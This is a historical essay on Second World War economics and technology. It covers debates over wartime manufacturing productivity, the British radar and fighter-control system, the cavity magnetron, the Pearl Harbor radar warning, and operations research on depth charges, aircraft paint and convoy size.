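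His solution relied on the armed forces' choice between broad types of aircraft, such as bombers and fighters, which depended on strategy and events at the front and hardly at all on how well any one factory was doing. He therefore predicted the demand facing each production line from the output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants. The records cover 61 plants and 83 models. They include the hours of direct labour that went into the last aircraft a plant delivered each month, counting work on parts made elsewhere.

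The published article finds that extra demand raised total factor productivity, with the gains concentrated in plants already short of capacity. The earlier discussion paper, Ilzetzki (2023), estimates that each additional 1 percent of demand raised productivity by about a third of 1 percent in the average plant. It also finds that in the year after a rise in demand, productivity grew by 60 to 100 percent more in plants that had been using their capacity heavily at the start of the war than in other plants.

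A plant that already runs around the clock has to find a better method to meet a new order, while one with idle machines can switch them on. Ilzetzki's records suggest how managers found better methods. Plants under pressure were more likely to replace custom work with production lines and interchangeable parts. They moved about a tenth of their production hours to outside feeder plants within six months of a rise in demand, while plants with spare capacity did not increase their outsourcing. They were also better at preventing absences and resignations.

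The evidence on production methods comes from newspapers and company reports, and Ilzetzki calls it only suggestive. The comparison between busy and less busy plants is less secure than the average effect. When one check in the online appendix to Ilzetzki's article allows for plant age, the usual measure of how well the method predicts demand falls to 3, and economists generally want at least 10. Plants' use of capacity is measured mainly from shift records, which can miss more intensive work within a shift. Still, the result fits the earlier history of the car companies, which did little to rearrange their factories for arms while they had a choice.

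### How every cost can fall while productivity falls

These studies mostly follow one product or production line at a time, but *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field, 2023) covers all of American manufacturing. Field estimates that total factor productivity fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. The wartime decline was steeper, at 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and 5.1 percent from 1941 to 1945. These rates imply that manufacturing was some 18 percent less productive in 1945 than in 1941, and had recovered about half the loss by 1948. Between 1929 and 1941, productivity had grown by about 3 percent a year.

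The method is standard growth accounting, which subtracts the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.7 × labour growth − 0.3 × capital growth

In 2018, Field had estimated the decline at only 0.55 percent a year, based on annual growth of 1.98 percent in output, 1.94 percent in labour and 3.90 percent in privately owned capital. His later estimate also counts government-owned factories and machines, which raises capital growth to 6.75 percent. Putting that figure into the 2018 equation gives a decline of 1.40 percent a year, so the government plants account for the whole difference between the two estimates. The size of the decline therefore depends on how much of the government equipment was still useful in 1948, which a critic could reasonably question, but productivity fell even when Field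 left the government plants out.

To explain how this fits with the learning curves, Field imagines an economy that makes only heavy bombers. It builds B-24s, stops to change its machine tools, and then builds the larger B-29. Suppose, for illustration, that the first B-24 takes 100 units of labour and the last takes 20, while the first B-29 takes 300 and the last takes 60. Labour per bomber falls by 80 percent during each production run. Except during the changeover, a visitor to the factory would see workers steadily improving, yet the last B-29 takes three times as much labour as the last B-24.

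Whether productivity has fallen depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. If it is worth three, productivity is the same as before the switch, but if it is worth only two, productivity has fallen by a third. The real B-29 cost about three times as much as the B-24, averaged over their production runs. It had a longer range, a larger bomb load, a pressurized cabin and a computer-based system for aiming its guns, and nobody can say exactly how much those improvements were worth.

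American industry made many such switches at once in 1942. Workers and managers who had become good at making cars and refrigerators started again near the top of a new curve. Field also points to that year's shortages, when firms hoarded materials and production lines repeatedly stopped for lack of parts, and to the loss of Asian rubber to Japan. The economic historian Hugh Rockoff offers a peacetime parallel in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* (2025). When Ford replaced the Model T with the Model A in 1927, it had to retool its whole production line, and output fell to 400,000 cars from about 1.55 million in 1926. By February 1929 it had sold a million of the new model.

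The change in products explains the wartime decline better than it explains the level in 1948, when factories were again making mostly civilian goods. Aircraft, ships and other transport equipment apart from cars made up 2.2 percent of manufacturing output in 1941, 20.7 percent in 1944 and 2.7 percent in 1948. Field attributes the lasting loss more to the civilian work that the war interrupted. Makers of cars and household appliances lost years of practice and development, and the government banned television production from April 1942 to August 1945. Much of the new equipment was also too specialized to be of much use after the war.

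### The price of a bomber

About 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had only one buyer and no ordinary market price. To measure real output, economists have to separate price increases from quality improvements. American statisticians do this for new cars by asking the maker how much the added features cost, and for computers by estimating from market prices what buyers will pay for more speed or memory. Neither method works for weapons that a company sells only to the government.

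The Commerce Department economists Milton Gilbert and George Jaszi lacked good data on munitions prices, so in 1943 they assumed that prices were flat. Other economists of the time, including Simon Kuznets, disputed that these prices were steady or falling. A defence price index that the government developed in the late 1970s, and later extended back to the war, shows them declining. Field uses the prices of consumer goods instead, and admits that this is open to question for munitions. If the defence index is right, real output and productivity during the war were higher than Field calculates.

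The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production cannot independently confirm that productivity grew, because by 1944 more than half of the index was based on hours worked, which officials had marked up by an assumed rate of productivity growth.

Field therefore sensibly puts more weight on the comparison between 1941 and 1948, when munitions were a small part of output. This makes the 1.4 percent figure considerably more reliable than the steeper wartime figures. The wartime figures fit the many accounts of shortages and stoppages, but different bomber prices could change them substantially.

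### Gordon's case for a lasting gain

Robert Gordon, another economist, takes nearly the opposite view in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), arguing that the war was perhaps the most important cause of the great mid-twentieth-century rise in American productivity. He says firms learned to produce efficiently under wartime pressure and kept using what they had learned to meet the enormous civilian demand that followed. Field quotes his reasoning: "technological progress does not regress. People do not forget." Gordon thinks the shipyards' experience applies to all of manufacturing, since nearly every branch had made military equipment or parts for it. According to Nintil's *Was World War II good for growth*, he does acknowledge the earlier objection that the war held back civilian investment.

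Some of the disagreement is about which part of the economy to measure. Gordon relies on economy-wide productivity. Even in Field's 2018 figures, productivity in private business outside farming grew by 1.29 percent a year between 1941 and 1948. But the gains came mainly from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which had to manage with little new capital during the war. This fits poorly with Gordon's explanation, which depends on arms factories. It is also somewhat similar to Ilzetzki's finding that a shortage of capacity forces managers to improve.

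Wartime production knowledge could lose its use even if nobody forgot it. Field accepts that plants became much better at building particular aircraft, but he thinks they learned only a moderate amount about building aircraft in general and almost nothing useful to the rest of manufacturing. Of the 21 American wartime aircraft with production runs of more than 5,000, most had gone out of production by the end of 1945. Only four military aircraft have had runs that long since. The B-52, the main American heavy bomber of the Cold War, had a run of 742. Knowing how to build a bomber an hour, as Ford claimed to do at Willow Run, was little use to an air force that wanted more complicated bombers and only a few dozen of them a year.

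Other wartime inventions lost their purpose when the shortages ended. Builders who could not get structural steel used kiln-dried timber to hold up factory roofs, and had little reason to continue once steel was available again. Field says that before Pearl Harbor, engineers had already finished designing every American aircraft that saw significant service in the war. The wartime achievement was to make them in quantity, with methods that the car and appliance industries had developed in the 1920s and 1930s.

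Some evidence suggests a more lasting effect. Ilzetzki found that aircraft plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, though only if they had been working near capacity. Knowledge gained in wartime production may have outlasted the products, or the firms best at inventing may also have been the busiest. Either way, this finding about patents at some aircraft plants is much more limited than Gordon's claim about manufacturing as a whole.

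### The 2025 symposium and the common ground

In 2025 economic historians discussed Field's book in a symposium, and most accepted its main argument. Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, found Field's challenge to the idea of an economic miracle convincing, and Vincent Geloso supplied supporting data from Canada. Peter Meyer raised a measurement problem, since the new wartime workers were often less experienced than the men they replaced, and lower skill could look like lower productivity. Field replied that experience in making civilian goods had lost much of its value, and that employers prized women for small-parts assembly. He reports that Gordon remains unconvinced.

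Rockoff accepts the fall in productivity but suspects that the war made engineers and managers more confident and more willing to spend money on new ideas. His example is his own father, a chemist at a rubber company who advised the War Production Board. His father filed about 0.8 successful patent applications a year before the war, 0.5 during it and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. Rockoff could not trace the later patents to anything specific his father had learned in the war, and thinks the company's growth is the likelier cause. Confidence may still have mattered, but as Field says, it is hard to know how to test that.

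Field also argues that even if manufacturing did become more productive during the war, the long-run benefit would still have been small, because most of what manufacturers learned was specific to products that the country soon stopped making. This argument is stronger than the productivity estimates alone because it does not depend on the prices assigned to products such as the B-29.

All sides of this dispute accept that output was extraordinary and that labour per unit fell steeply once a product was in steady production. Field himself calls the gains on particular models uncontroversial. There is also little doubt that government spending brought a depressed economy to full employment. The dispute is over how much the productivity gains were worth after allowing for the cost of switching products, and whether any of them lasted. A government that needs bombers quickly may accept the switching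 costs because output matters more to it than efficiency. But forecasts that extend a steep learning curve over several years, as some forecasts of robot output do, depend on the assumption that factories will keep making much the same thing.

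## Radar and the British air-defence system

Extra fighters do little for a defending air force if their pilots cannot find the enemy. *Radar Contact!* (DeGering, 2018), a history of early radar and fighter control, reports that fighters in the Royal Air Force (RAF) exercises of summer 1934 missed half of the "hostile" bombers that came over in daylight. By the summer of 1940, British fighters were regularly meeting German formations near the coast. Radar, which locates distant objects from the radio waves they reflect, made this possible. The British did most of the work in peacetime, although it looks like one of the fastest adoptions of the war.

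### From Daventry to a chain of stations

Late in 1934 the Air Ministry set up a committee under Henry Tizard, a scientist and government adviser, to look for new defences against bombers. The committee asked Robert Watson-Watt, a government radio researcher, whether radio waves could damage an aircraft or disable its crew. He concluded that they could not, but that they might reveal the aircraft's position. For a first test, dated to 26 February 1935 in University of Edinburgh (2024) lecture slides, his team set up a receiver near the BBC's short-wave station at Daventry and had a bomber fly up and down the transmitter's beam. They detected the bomber at up to about eight miles.

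The BBC transmitter sent a continuous signal, so the team could detect an aircraft but not measure its distance. In May a handful of scientists moved to a disused airfield at Orfordness, on the Suffolk coast, with a first-year budget of £12,300. There they built a transmitter that sent short pulses instead. Their first photographic record of an aircraft's echo, which Watson-Watt includes in *British Radar in WW2*, dates from 24 July 1935. By the end of that month they could detect aircraft up to 39 miles away, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

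In September 1935, before anyone had built a prototype station, the ministry approved £60,000 for five of them on the coast. DeGering puts the cost at £10 million by Good Friday 1939, when a network of 29 stations began a constant watch along the east coast. The research staff stayed small for some time. The 1936 budget for Bawdsey Manor, the team's next home, provided for 10 scientific officers and about 26 assistants.

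### How a station found an aircraft

The coastal network, Chain Home, used steel transmitter towers 350 feet high and wooden receiver towers of 240 feet. The transmitter flooded a wide area with pulses of radio waves 11 to 13 metres long. An aircraft reflected a tiny part of each pulse back to the receiver, where the echo appeared as a blip on a screen. The delay gave the distance:

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

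Radar measures an aircraft's distance by timing the echo of a radio pulse. The distance is the echo time multiplied by the speed of light, then divided by two because the pulse travels out and back. An echo from 80 miles away takes about 0.86 thousandths of a second to return. Hugh Dowding headed Fighter Command, the part of the RAF that defended Britain, from 1936 to 1940. In his official despatch, *The Battle of Britain*, Dowding (1946) put radar's average effective range at about 80 miles and the best at nearly 200.

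Operators estimated direction by comparing the echo in crossed aerials, and height by comparing it in aerials at different levels. Both estimates were poor. Distances were right to within a mile or two, but an error in direction could put the estimated position as much as 20 miles from the aircraft.

The remedy was to rely on distances from two stations. Each distance placed the aircraft on a circle around that station, and the aircraft was at a point where the two circles crossed. Stations were on average 30 miles apart. At that spacing, if one station's distance was a mile too long and the other's a mile too short, the position of an aircraft 80 miles out to sea would be about 5 miles off. A ten-degree error in one station's bearing would put it 14 miles off.

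Chain Home could not detect aircraft below 1,000 feet. From late 1939 the RAF added smaller Chain Home Low stations with rotating aerials to cover low altitudes. These had a range of only about 30 miles and could not measure height accurately. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, raiders disappeared from radar once they crossed the coast, because the Chain Home stations faced out to sea and echoes from the land interfered with the smaller ones.

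### From the echo to the fighter

The Dowding system, as historians call it, was the organization that used radar detections from the coast to tell British pilots where to fly.

Radar stations telephoned their readings to the filter room at Fighter Command's headquarters in Stanmore, north-west of London. An early device for handling the readings was so unreliable that staff soon replaced it with the telephone, according to Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities*. Several stations often reported the same raid with different positions, heights and numbers of aircraft, so filterers compared the reports, rejected the poor ones and worked out a single track. Filter room staff also had to decide whether the aircraft were friendly, which Dowding considered their most difficult and most important task. Liaison officers from Bomber Command and Coastal Command sat in the room with details of their own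 flights. During 1940, British aircraft also began to carry a device that changed their radar echo recognizably.

Tellers then read the finished tracks down direct telephone lines to operations rooms at the command, its regional groups and the smaller sectors within each group. In each room, plotters moved counters across a large map table. The counters came in three colours, one for each five-minute period, so that staff could clear away old positions after fifteen minutes. German bombers flew at roughly 250 miles an hour, so a raid covered more than 20 miles in five minutes. Inland, Observer Corps spotters followed raids by eye and ear and telephoned in their reports.

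Each level made its own decisions. Fighter Command decided which group should take a raid when there was any doubt, and controlled the air-raid warnings for about 130 districts. The group commander chose which sector should meet the raid and how many fighters to send. The sector commander picked the squadrons and steered them. He could see the enemy's track and the position of his own fighters on his table. Ground stations located the fighters by taking bearings on a signal that selected aircraft sent for 15 seconds in every minute. Controllers gave orders by radio in a simple spoken code, in which "Vector 230" meant a course of 230 degrees. Pilots still had to see the enemy themselves before they could attack.

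Radar supplied measurements, and people judged which of them to believe, which aircraft were hostile, how many fighters to risk and when to sound the sirens. Dowding left tactical control to the sectors because he thought that his headquarters could not exercise it and that even the group commanders would be too busy to do so in heavy fighting.

Much of the organization was older than radar. By the end of the First World War, London already had a control room where plotters with headphones marked raiders on a map as observation posts reported them. Radar gave such control rooms much earlier warning, and the RAF then had to speed up the rest of the work to take advantage of it. *Making vision into power* (Judkins, 2008) analyses the British effort with a model of defence procurement in which equipment is only one of eight things to develop together. Others include training, personnel and organization.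 The comparison with Germany supports this approach. Air of Authority, a reference site on the RAF, describes British radar as in many ways inferior to German radar of the time but better organized.

### What the exercises changed

The first exercise with radar, in September 1936, was a disaster. Shortages had delayed construction, and the radar station at Bawdsey had only one transmitter tower. The RAF took over the station in March 1937. In April, up to ten bombers a day flew against it in tests, and operators routinely plotted aircraft up to 80 miles away.

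Meanwhile, a small group of RAF officers and a scientist ran trials at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London, to work out how to direct a fighter to a moving bomber. Tizard, who had proposed the trials, suggested a rule of equal angles. The controller draws a line from the fighters to the bombers and measures the angle between that line and the bombers' course. He then sends the fighters off at the same angle from their end of the line, so that the two courses and the line form a triangle with two equal sides. Aircraft flying at the same speed therefore reach the meeting point together, and faster fighters get there first.

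The method worked well until the bombers began to change course, which forced the controller to calculate a new angle each time from positions that were already out of date. During one trial the station commander saw that the calculated course was wrong, estimated a new one by eye and brought the fighter to its target. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work without formal calculation. After about a year of trials, the best controllers could handle four interceptions at once.

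By August 1937 three radar stations were reporting, and they often gave different positions for the same aircraft. Scientists set up the first experimental filter room at Bawdsey to reconcile these positions. A report on the exercise also calculated how fast people would have to talk, a problem that better radar sets could not have solved. A sector needed a new position for each raid every minute, and a teller passing on information from five stations would have to speak five times as fast as a station's observer.

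Five radar stations took part in the exercises of August 1938. A team under E. C. Williams, a scientist at Bawdsey, arranged test flights to measure the stations' errors in direction, and found that the best basic method of filtering was to plot where the distances measured from two stations crossed. The scientists also found that RAF personnel who had watched the screens for two or three hours a day over six months were better operators than the scientists themselves. Other scientists sat in the fighter groups' operations rooms and suggested changes, most of which the RAF adopted at once. Their superintendent, A. P. Rowe, apparently named this work operational research, and the armed forces later applied it to many other problems.

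The RAF's own staff ran the filter room at Stanmore in its first major test, the summer exercises of 1939. The scientists who came to observe were so useful that Dowding asked to keep a section of them there permanently. By then most of the faults the exercises exposed were in handling information, and new procedures and practice corrected them.

### The system in battle

For the first ten months of the war, Germany sent mostly small raids against Britain. These gave Fighter Command more practice, and the scientists at Stanmore analysed almost every failure to intercept a daylight raid. One weak point was the filterers, who were at first non-commissioned wireless operators without the authority to challenge a station's report. Early in 1940 the scientists persuaded the command to use commissioned officers instead. The RAF's selection centre had only a vague idea of what the job required and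 thought stockbrokers would suit it best. The stockbrokers were capable but turned out to be unsuited to the work.

The battle began in July 1940 and soon exposed problems that the exercises had not solved. According to Dowding, radar estimates of the number of aircraft were sometimes wrong by 300 or 400 percent. On 15 August, operators in the north reported a raid of about 30 aircraft, but the fighters sent to meet it found well over 100. Large raids sometimes overloaded the whole reporting chain. The scientists wanted to divide the work of the single filter room at Stanmore among the groups. Dowding's successor, Sholto Douglas, reported in The London Gazette that this required so much new telephone wiring that the change was not complete until September 1941.

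Even in wartime, some decisions were slow. In February 1940 Dowding asked for more airfields, better communications and better warning of raids in the south and west of England. He received approval on 8 May, and the defences there were still very incomplete when German aircraft began to attack from captured French airfields.

Defence against night raids was a more serious weakness. Controllers could not guide a fighter close enough for its pilot to see a bomber in the dark unless a searchlight happened to light it. A new type of radar combined a rotating aerial with a new kind of screen, the plan position indicator, which showed fighter and bomber together as if from above. This let a controller guide the pilot directly, without waiting for filtered positions. The first operational set entered service on 18 October 1940, and there were 12 by January 1941. Training controllers was harder.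 When the American air forces later ran their own course for controllers, only 187 of 486 trainees passed.

Nobody can measure exactly how much the system contributed to Britain's survival in 1940. Dowding wrote that no other means could have provided the warnings, though he was not a neutral judge. He also thought that once aircraft production had improved, the main danger was a lack of trained pilots. That shortage made it especially valuable to avoid useless patrols, and German commanders apparently did not understand how the British kept avoiding them. By DeGering's account, the Germans also helped Britain by shifting their attacks from airfields and radar stations to aircraft factories and then London.

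### The four dates

| | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working prototype | July 1935 | The Orfordness set detected aircraft at up to 39 miles |
| First operational use | September 1938 | Five stations operated continuously during the Munich crisis, when war with Germany seemed close |
| Use at scale | April 1939 | 29 stations kept constant watch on the east coast |
| Start of dependence | Between September 1939 and July 1940 | Fighter Command had no other way to get early enough warning |

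Some of these dates are debatable. The RAF was already running the Bawdsey radar station in 1937, but only for tests and exercises. The date for use at scale applies only to the east coast. Air defence came to depend on radar gradually, as the expected attacks grew too large for observers and standing patrols to handle.

Britain took 43 months to get from the first order for stations in September 1935 to constant watch in April 1939, slightly longer than Ford needed to bring Willow Run to its best output. The Daventry trial took place nearly five and a half years before the Battle of Britain, and four and a half of those years were peacetime. Dowding described the system as the result of successive steps over about four years. As Lynch writes in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Britain already had an integrated air-defence system when the attack came. Fear of war produced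 the money and urgency to build that system, and the war itself mainly added stations, staff and experience.

### The cavity magnetron

The next generation of radar used waves about 10 centimetres long. The width of a radar beam is roughly proportional to the wavelength divided by the aerial's width, so shorter waves allow a small aerial to produce a narrow beam. The American SCR-584 anti-aircraft radar had a dish 6 feet across. An equally narrow beam at Chain Home's wavelength would have required an aerial more than 700 feet wide, too large for a lorry or an aircraft.

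Existing valves could not generate such short waves with enough power. In late February 1940 John Randall and Harry Boot, physicists at the University of Birmingham, solved the problem with the cavity magnetron. In it, a magnetic field bends a stream of electrons past a ring of hollow chambers in a metal block. The electrons set up radio oscillations in the chambers, somewhat as air blown across the opening of a whistle produces a note.

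Britain had little industrial capacity left to exploit the invention. In September 1940, during the Battle of Britain, a delegation organized by Tizard, known as the Tizard Mission, took a magnetron and other secret military technology to the United States to get help developing and manufacturing it. On 24 October, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened its Radiation Laboratory to develop microwave radar. The laboratory grew from about 30 people to 3,897 in August 1945, with contracts totalling $106.8 million, and became the largest contractor of the US Office of Scientific Research and Development.

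It took between one and four years to turn the magnetron into useful equipment, depending on the job. The Royal Navy had centimetric radar sets on some escort ships in 1941, little more than a year after the first magnetron worked. By the end of 1942, several squadrons of Pathfinders, the aircraft that marked targets for other bombers, had the RAF's H2S, which gave crews a rough picture of the ground below. Every British four-engined bomber carried it by the end of the war. The SCR-720, an American set for night fighters, entered service only in 1944.

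The fastest of these cases took much less than the three years between the Orfordness set and the Munich crisis. Wartime funding and the large American laboratory explain some of the difference. But centimetric radar also went to armed forces that already had operators, repair workshops and a clear idea of what radar was for, none of which Watson-Watt's team had in 1935. The dates alone cannot show how much of the gain in speed came from the war and how much from this earlier work.

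### The warning at Opana

The American radar station at Opana, on the north coast of the Hawaiian island of Oahu, detected the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor more than half an hour before the first bombs fell, but the warning made no difference. The station used an SCR-270, a mobile early-warning set that the US Army had introduced in 1940. Because spare parts were short, most of the island's radars ran only from 4 to 7 in the morning. On 7 December 1941 the two privates at Opana, George Elliott and Joseph Lockard, kept theirs on after 7 for practice. At 7.02 they saw a large number of aircraft approaching from the north and telephoned the information centre at Fort Shafter, near Honolulu.

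Most of the centre's staff had gone to breakfast when their watch ended. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot who had been there only once before. Tyler knew that American B-17 bombers were due from California that morning. He assumed that the radar had found them and told the operators not to worry. Elliott and Lockard went on plotting the aircraft until 7.40, when they lost the echo. The Army sent up no fighters before the attack began. DeGering judges the episode "more of a failure of organization than of technology".

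It is hard to blame Tyler alone. At Stanmore, liaison officers would have checked the report against a list of friendly flights, and a group commander would have had squadrons ready to take off within five minutes. Even if Tyler had guessed correctly, a warning would have helped only to the extent that fighter pilots and gun crews were ready to act on it.

US Army officers had watched the British system at work throughout the Battle of Britain. But Hawaii received its first radar sets only in July 1941, and the officer responsible for fighter operations in Hawaii returned from the mainland, where he had studied an exercise, three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. He had come back to begin building a proper warning system. Fighter Command had practised with radar for more than three years before it faced a major attack, compared with five months for the Army in Hawaii.

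## Operations research in the Battle of the Atlantic

The scientists who had helped the RAF interpret its radar reports soon did similar work elsewhere. In operations research, which the British call operational research, scientists use data and mathematics to advise on how to conduct operations. Its best-known results come from the Battle of the Atlantic, in which German submarines, called U-boats, tried to cut off Britain's supplies of food, fuel and arms. In 1941 U-boats sank about 2.2 million tons of shipping, and Germany lost only 35 of them. British scientists studied the records and recommended setting depth charges to explode at shallower depths, painting aircraft white and using larger convoys, none of which required a major invention.

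### Blackett's groups

Patrick Blackett, an experimental physicist who had fought at Jutland in the First World War, did more than anyone to spread the method. In September 1940 he formed a research group for Anti-Aircraft Command, which controlled the guns defending Britain. He recruited physiologists, mathematicians, surveyors and other scientists without special knowledge of radio, and the group became known as Blackett's Circus. Its members spent nights at gun sites during the raids on London. They found that sloping ground and nearby metal huts distorted the guns' radar readings, so the Army covered the ground around the receivers with wire netting.

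In March 1941 Blackett became scientific adviser to Coastal Command, the part of the RAF that protected shipping, and he set up a research section there in June. Bomber Command asked for its own section in August and had one by September. In January 1942 Blackett moved to the Admiralty to direct operational research for the Royal Navy, and the physicist E. J. Williams took over at Coastal Command.

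The operations research sections were small. According to Lancaster University, Coastal Command's section averaged 16 members, never had more than about 25, and included physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and biologists. Bomber Command's section had a staff of 36 by the end of 1942, and 48 scientific officers with 34 assistants by 1944. In March 1945, about 200 scientific officers were doing this work in RAF commands at home and overseas.

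The US Navy set up an anti-submarine group in 1942 after receiving a paper by Blackett, and Bomber Command's scientists helped the American bomber force in Britain start an operations research section later that year. The Americans also recruited businessmen and lawyers. The naval group worked differently from Blackett's. McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* describes how officers showed the physicist Philip Morse and his team a room full of reports on submarine actions. The team glanced at a few, then spent a week working out a mathematical theory of search before reading the rest. The British usually looked for patterns in the data first and explained them later, if at all.

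By January 1942 the RAF's three main home commands and the Admiralty all had operations research sections, so that month is a reasonable date for the method's use at scale. This was more than three years after its first full trial, in the 1938 air-defence exercises, which is slow for a method that needed only a few dozen people and access to records. The RAF waited until Fighter Command's section had proved its worth before creating others. The armed forces probably never came to depend on the method as Fighter Command depended on radar. Bomber Command could still have flown its aircraft without operations research, although Arthur Harris, who led the command from 1942, called modern war without it "unthinkable".

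### Depth charges that exploded too deep

A depth charge is a bomb that explodes under water, usually at a preset depth. Coastal Command obtained its first 700 from the Admiralty in August 1940, according to Baxter, a historian of the weapon. Aircraft dropped them in a line, called a stick, across a U-boat's path.

Depth charges were usually set to explode at 100 to 150 feet. An average of 50 seconds passed between a U-boat's disappearance and the aircraft's arrival overhead, and the setting reflected how deep the boat could go in that time. Because the boat could also turn, the RAF advised crews to spread the charges widely.

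Williams saw that this aimed the charges at the boats crews were least likely to hit. A boat that had been under for most of a minute might be at the right depth, but crews no longer knew its position. When a boat was slow to dive, crews knew where it was, but it was still near the surface and the charges exploded far beneath it. The 250-pound charge could destroy a submarine only within 15 to 20 feet, so one that exploded at 100 feet could not destroy a boat less than 80 feet down.

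Williams's report covered attacks up to August 1941. Assessors had classed only about 1 percent of them as certain sinkings and another 2.5 percent as probable sinkings, with some damage in a further 15 percent. In about 40 percent of attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds. Williams estimated that such a boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been submerged for longer. He recommended ignoring the long-submerged boats, setting depth charges to explode at 25 feet, and dropping them closer together.

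An RAF paper had made much the same point about surfaced boats in December 1939, and Coastal Command's staff accepted it, but the settings stayed deep. Walton, in a study of the command's research section, describes a long effort to persuade the air staff with evidence. The existing charges also could not explode at less than 100 feet. A firing device that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942, nearly a year after the last attacks in Williams's data.

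The scientists also wanted a stronger explosive. They estimated that the chance of catching a U-boat within the lethal distance rose with the cube of that distance, so increasing the distance by 20 percent would raise the chance by nearly three quarters (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). But the Admiralty, which allocated explosives for the war at sea, gave priority to torpedoes and its own ships' anti-submarine weapons. Coastal Command did not get depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, until April 1942.

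Results were still disappointing at the end of 1942, despite the shallower settings. The air staff now wanted a bigger bomb, while the scientists wanted a larger number of small ones. According to the Air Ministry's official history, the real progress came from studying photographs of attacks to see how accurately crews were aiming, while the depth charge stayed the same. The share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank their target rose from 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944.

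The shallow setting deserves a good deal of the credit for this, though its effect can't be separated from those of the new explosive and better aim. The scientists also had failures. They put considerable effort into a low-level bombsight that did not work well, and were pessimistic about the one that eventually did. Crews who judged the moment of release by eye sank more U-boats than those who used a bombsight.

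### White aircraft

An aircraft could attack only if it found the U-boat before the boat had time to dive. Coastal Command's scientists reviewed all the sightings up to May 1941 and found that nearly 40 percent of the boats were already diving when the aircrew first saw them. In another 20 percent, only the periscope was showing. At least 60 percent of the boats had therefore seen the aircraft first, and an unknown number of others had escaped unseen.

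Many of the aircraft were black, a colour that Bomber Command used to hide from searchlights at night. A lookout on a U-boat usually saw an aircraft against a bright, cloudy sky. The only light on its underside came from the sea and was about a twentieth as strong as the light from the sky. Even a perfectly white underside would therefore look dark from below, but black made the contrast as strong as possible.

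One of Coastal Command's groups had asked to try light blue paint in the spring of 1941, before the research section existed. The scientists encouraged these trials and supplied the reasoning, and by the end of the year the command was painting the undersides and sides of its anti-submarine aircraft white. Walton reports that the change increased detection of U-boats still on the surface by 20 percent. He adds that German crews were also becoming less well trained, so some of the gain may have come from worse lookouts. The gain was modest compared with the rise in lethality, but paint was cheap, and catching more U-boats on the surface multiplied the effect of the deadlier attacks.

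### The size of a convoy

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, with warships around the edge to keep U-boats out. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website that quotes Blackett at length, the Admiralty considered about forty ships the best size for a convoy and sixty the maximum, because officers believed that large convoys were more dangerous. Its rule for escorts was three, plus one for every ten merchant ships.

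Blackett noticed that the two rules were inconsistent. Three convoys of twenty ships would get five escorts each, or fifteen in all, while a single convoy of sixty would get only nine. This difference made sense only if large convoys were easier to protect.

After heavy losses in the autumn of 1942, his group looked for a remedy that did not have to wait for more aircraft, and examined two years of convoy records. Convoys of fewer than forty ships averaged 32 ships and had lost 2.5 percent of their ships. Larger convoys averaged 54 ships and had lost 1.1 percent. That works out at 0.8 ships lost per small convoy and 0.6 per large one, so larger convoys did not lose more ships.

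The group then spent several weeks finding out why, partly from interrogations of captured U-boat crews. A merchant ship's risk depended on the chance that a U-boat would sight the convoy, the chance that it would get past the escorts, and the number of ships it would then sink. A large convoy was hardly easier to sight than a small one. A U-boat that got past the escorts had more targets than it could attack in a convoy of either size, so it sank about the same number of ships.

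A U-boat's chance of getting past the escorts depended on how many there were per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Doubling the number of merchant ships at the same spacing doubles the convoy's area but multiplies the perimeter the escorts must guard by only about 1.4, the square root of two. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, treat a U-boat's chance of getting through as inversely proportional to the number of escorts per mile. On that assumption, and with the same number of U-boats attacking each convoy, sixty merchant ships would fare as follows.

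| | Two convoys of 30, six escorts each | One convoy of 60, nine escorts | One convoy of 60, twelve escorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter of each convoy | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Escorts per mile of perimeter | 1 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| Total ships lost (two convoys = 100) | 100 | 47 | 35 |

The middle column uses the Admiralty's own rule for escorts. Combining the two convoys would have roughly halved the losses and freed three warships for other work.

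Blackett knew he was asking the Navy to reverse a long-held policy. Before making the recommendation, he asked himself what size of convoy he would choose if his children had to cross the Atlantic. After what he called "some weeks of earnest argument", the Admiralty issued new orders in the spring of 1943, and convoys of up to a hundred ships were soon crossing.

The Admiralty accepted the finding within weeks, but nobody produced it until more than three years into the war. The idea itself was old. According to Waters (1996), in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945*, English and Dutch naval commanders had preferred large convoys from the seventeenth century to the early nineteenth. An earlier instalment of the same work describes a mathematical analysis of convoy defence by a Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in civilian life. The Admiralty printed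 the analysis early in 1918 but ignored it, and Waters, a naval staff historian, found it in the vaults after the Second World War.

The case for large convoys also depended on how the Germans fought. U-boat commanders preferred to slip inside a convoy and attack individual ships at close range. The Admiralty's scientists worried that U-boats might instead stay outside the escorts and fire long-range torpedoes together into the mass of ships, in which case a large convoy would suffer more hits. Lloyd and colleagues tested this tactic with a computer simulation based on two real convoys and concluded that it would have sunk many more ships. The German navy never adopted it, which they attribute to the navy's lack of operations research, the personal command style of Admiral Karl Dönitz, who led the U-boats, and a Nazi culture that celebrated individual aces.

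### Advisers without command

In 1941 Blackett wrote a short note, *Scientists at the Operational Level*, on how operations research groups should work. He wanted them inside headquarters because secrecy kept combat reports, signals and track charts away from technical laboratories. He thought the ablest officers were too busy with executive posts to do detailed analysis, and few had training in probability. Scientists could also help commanders avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

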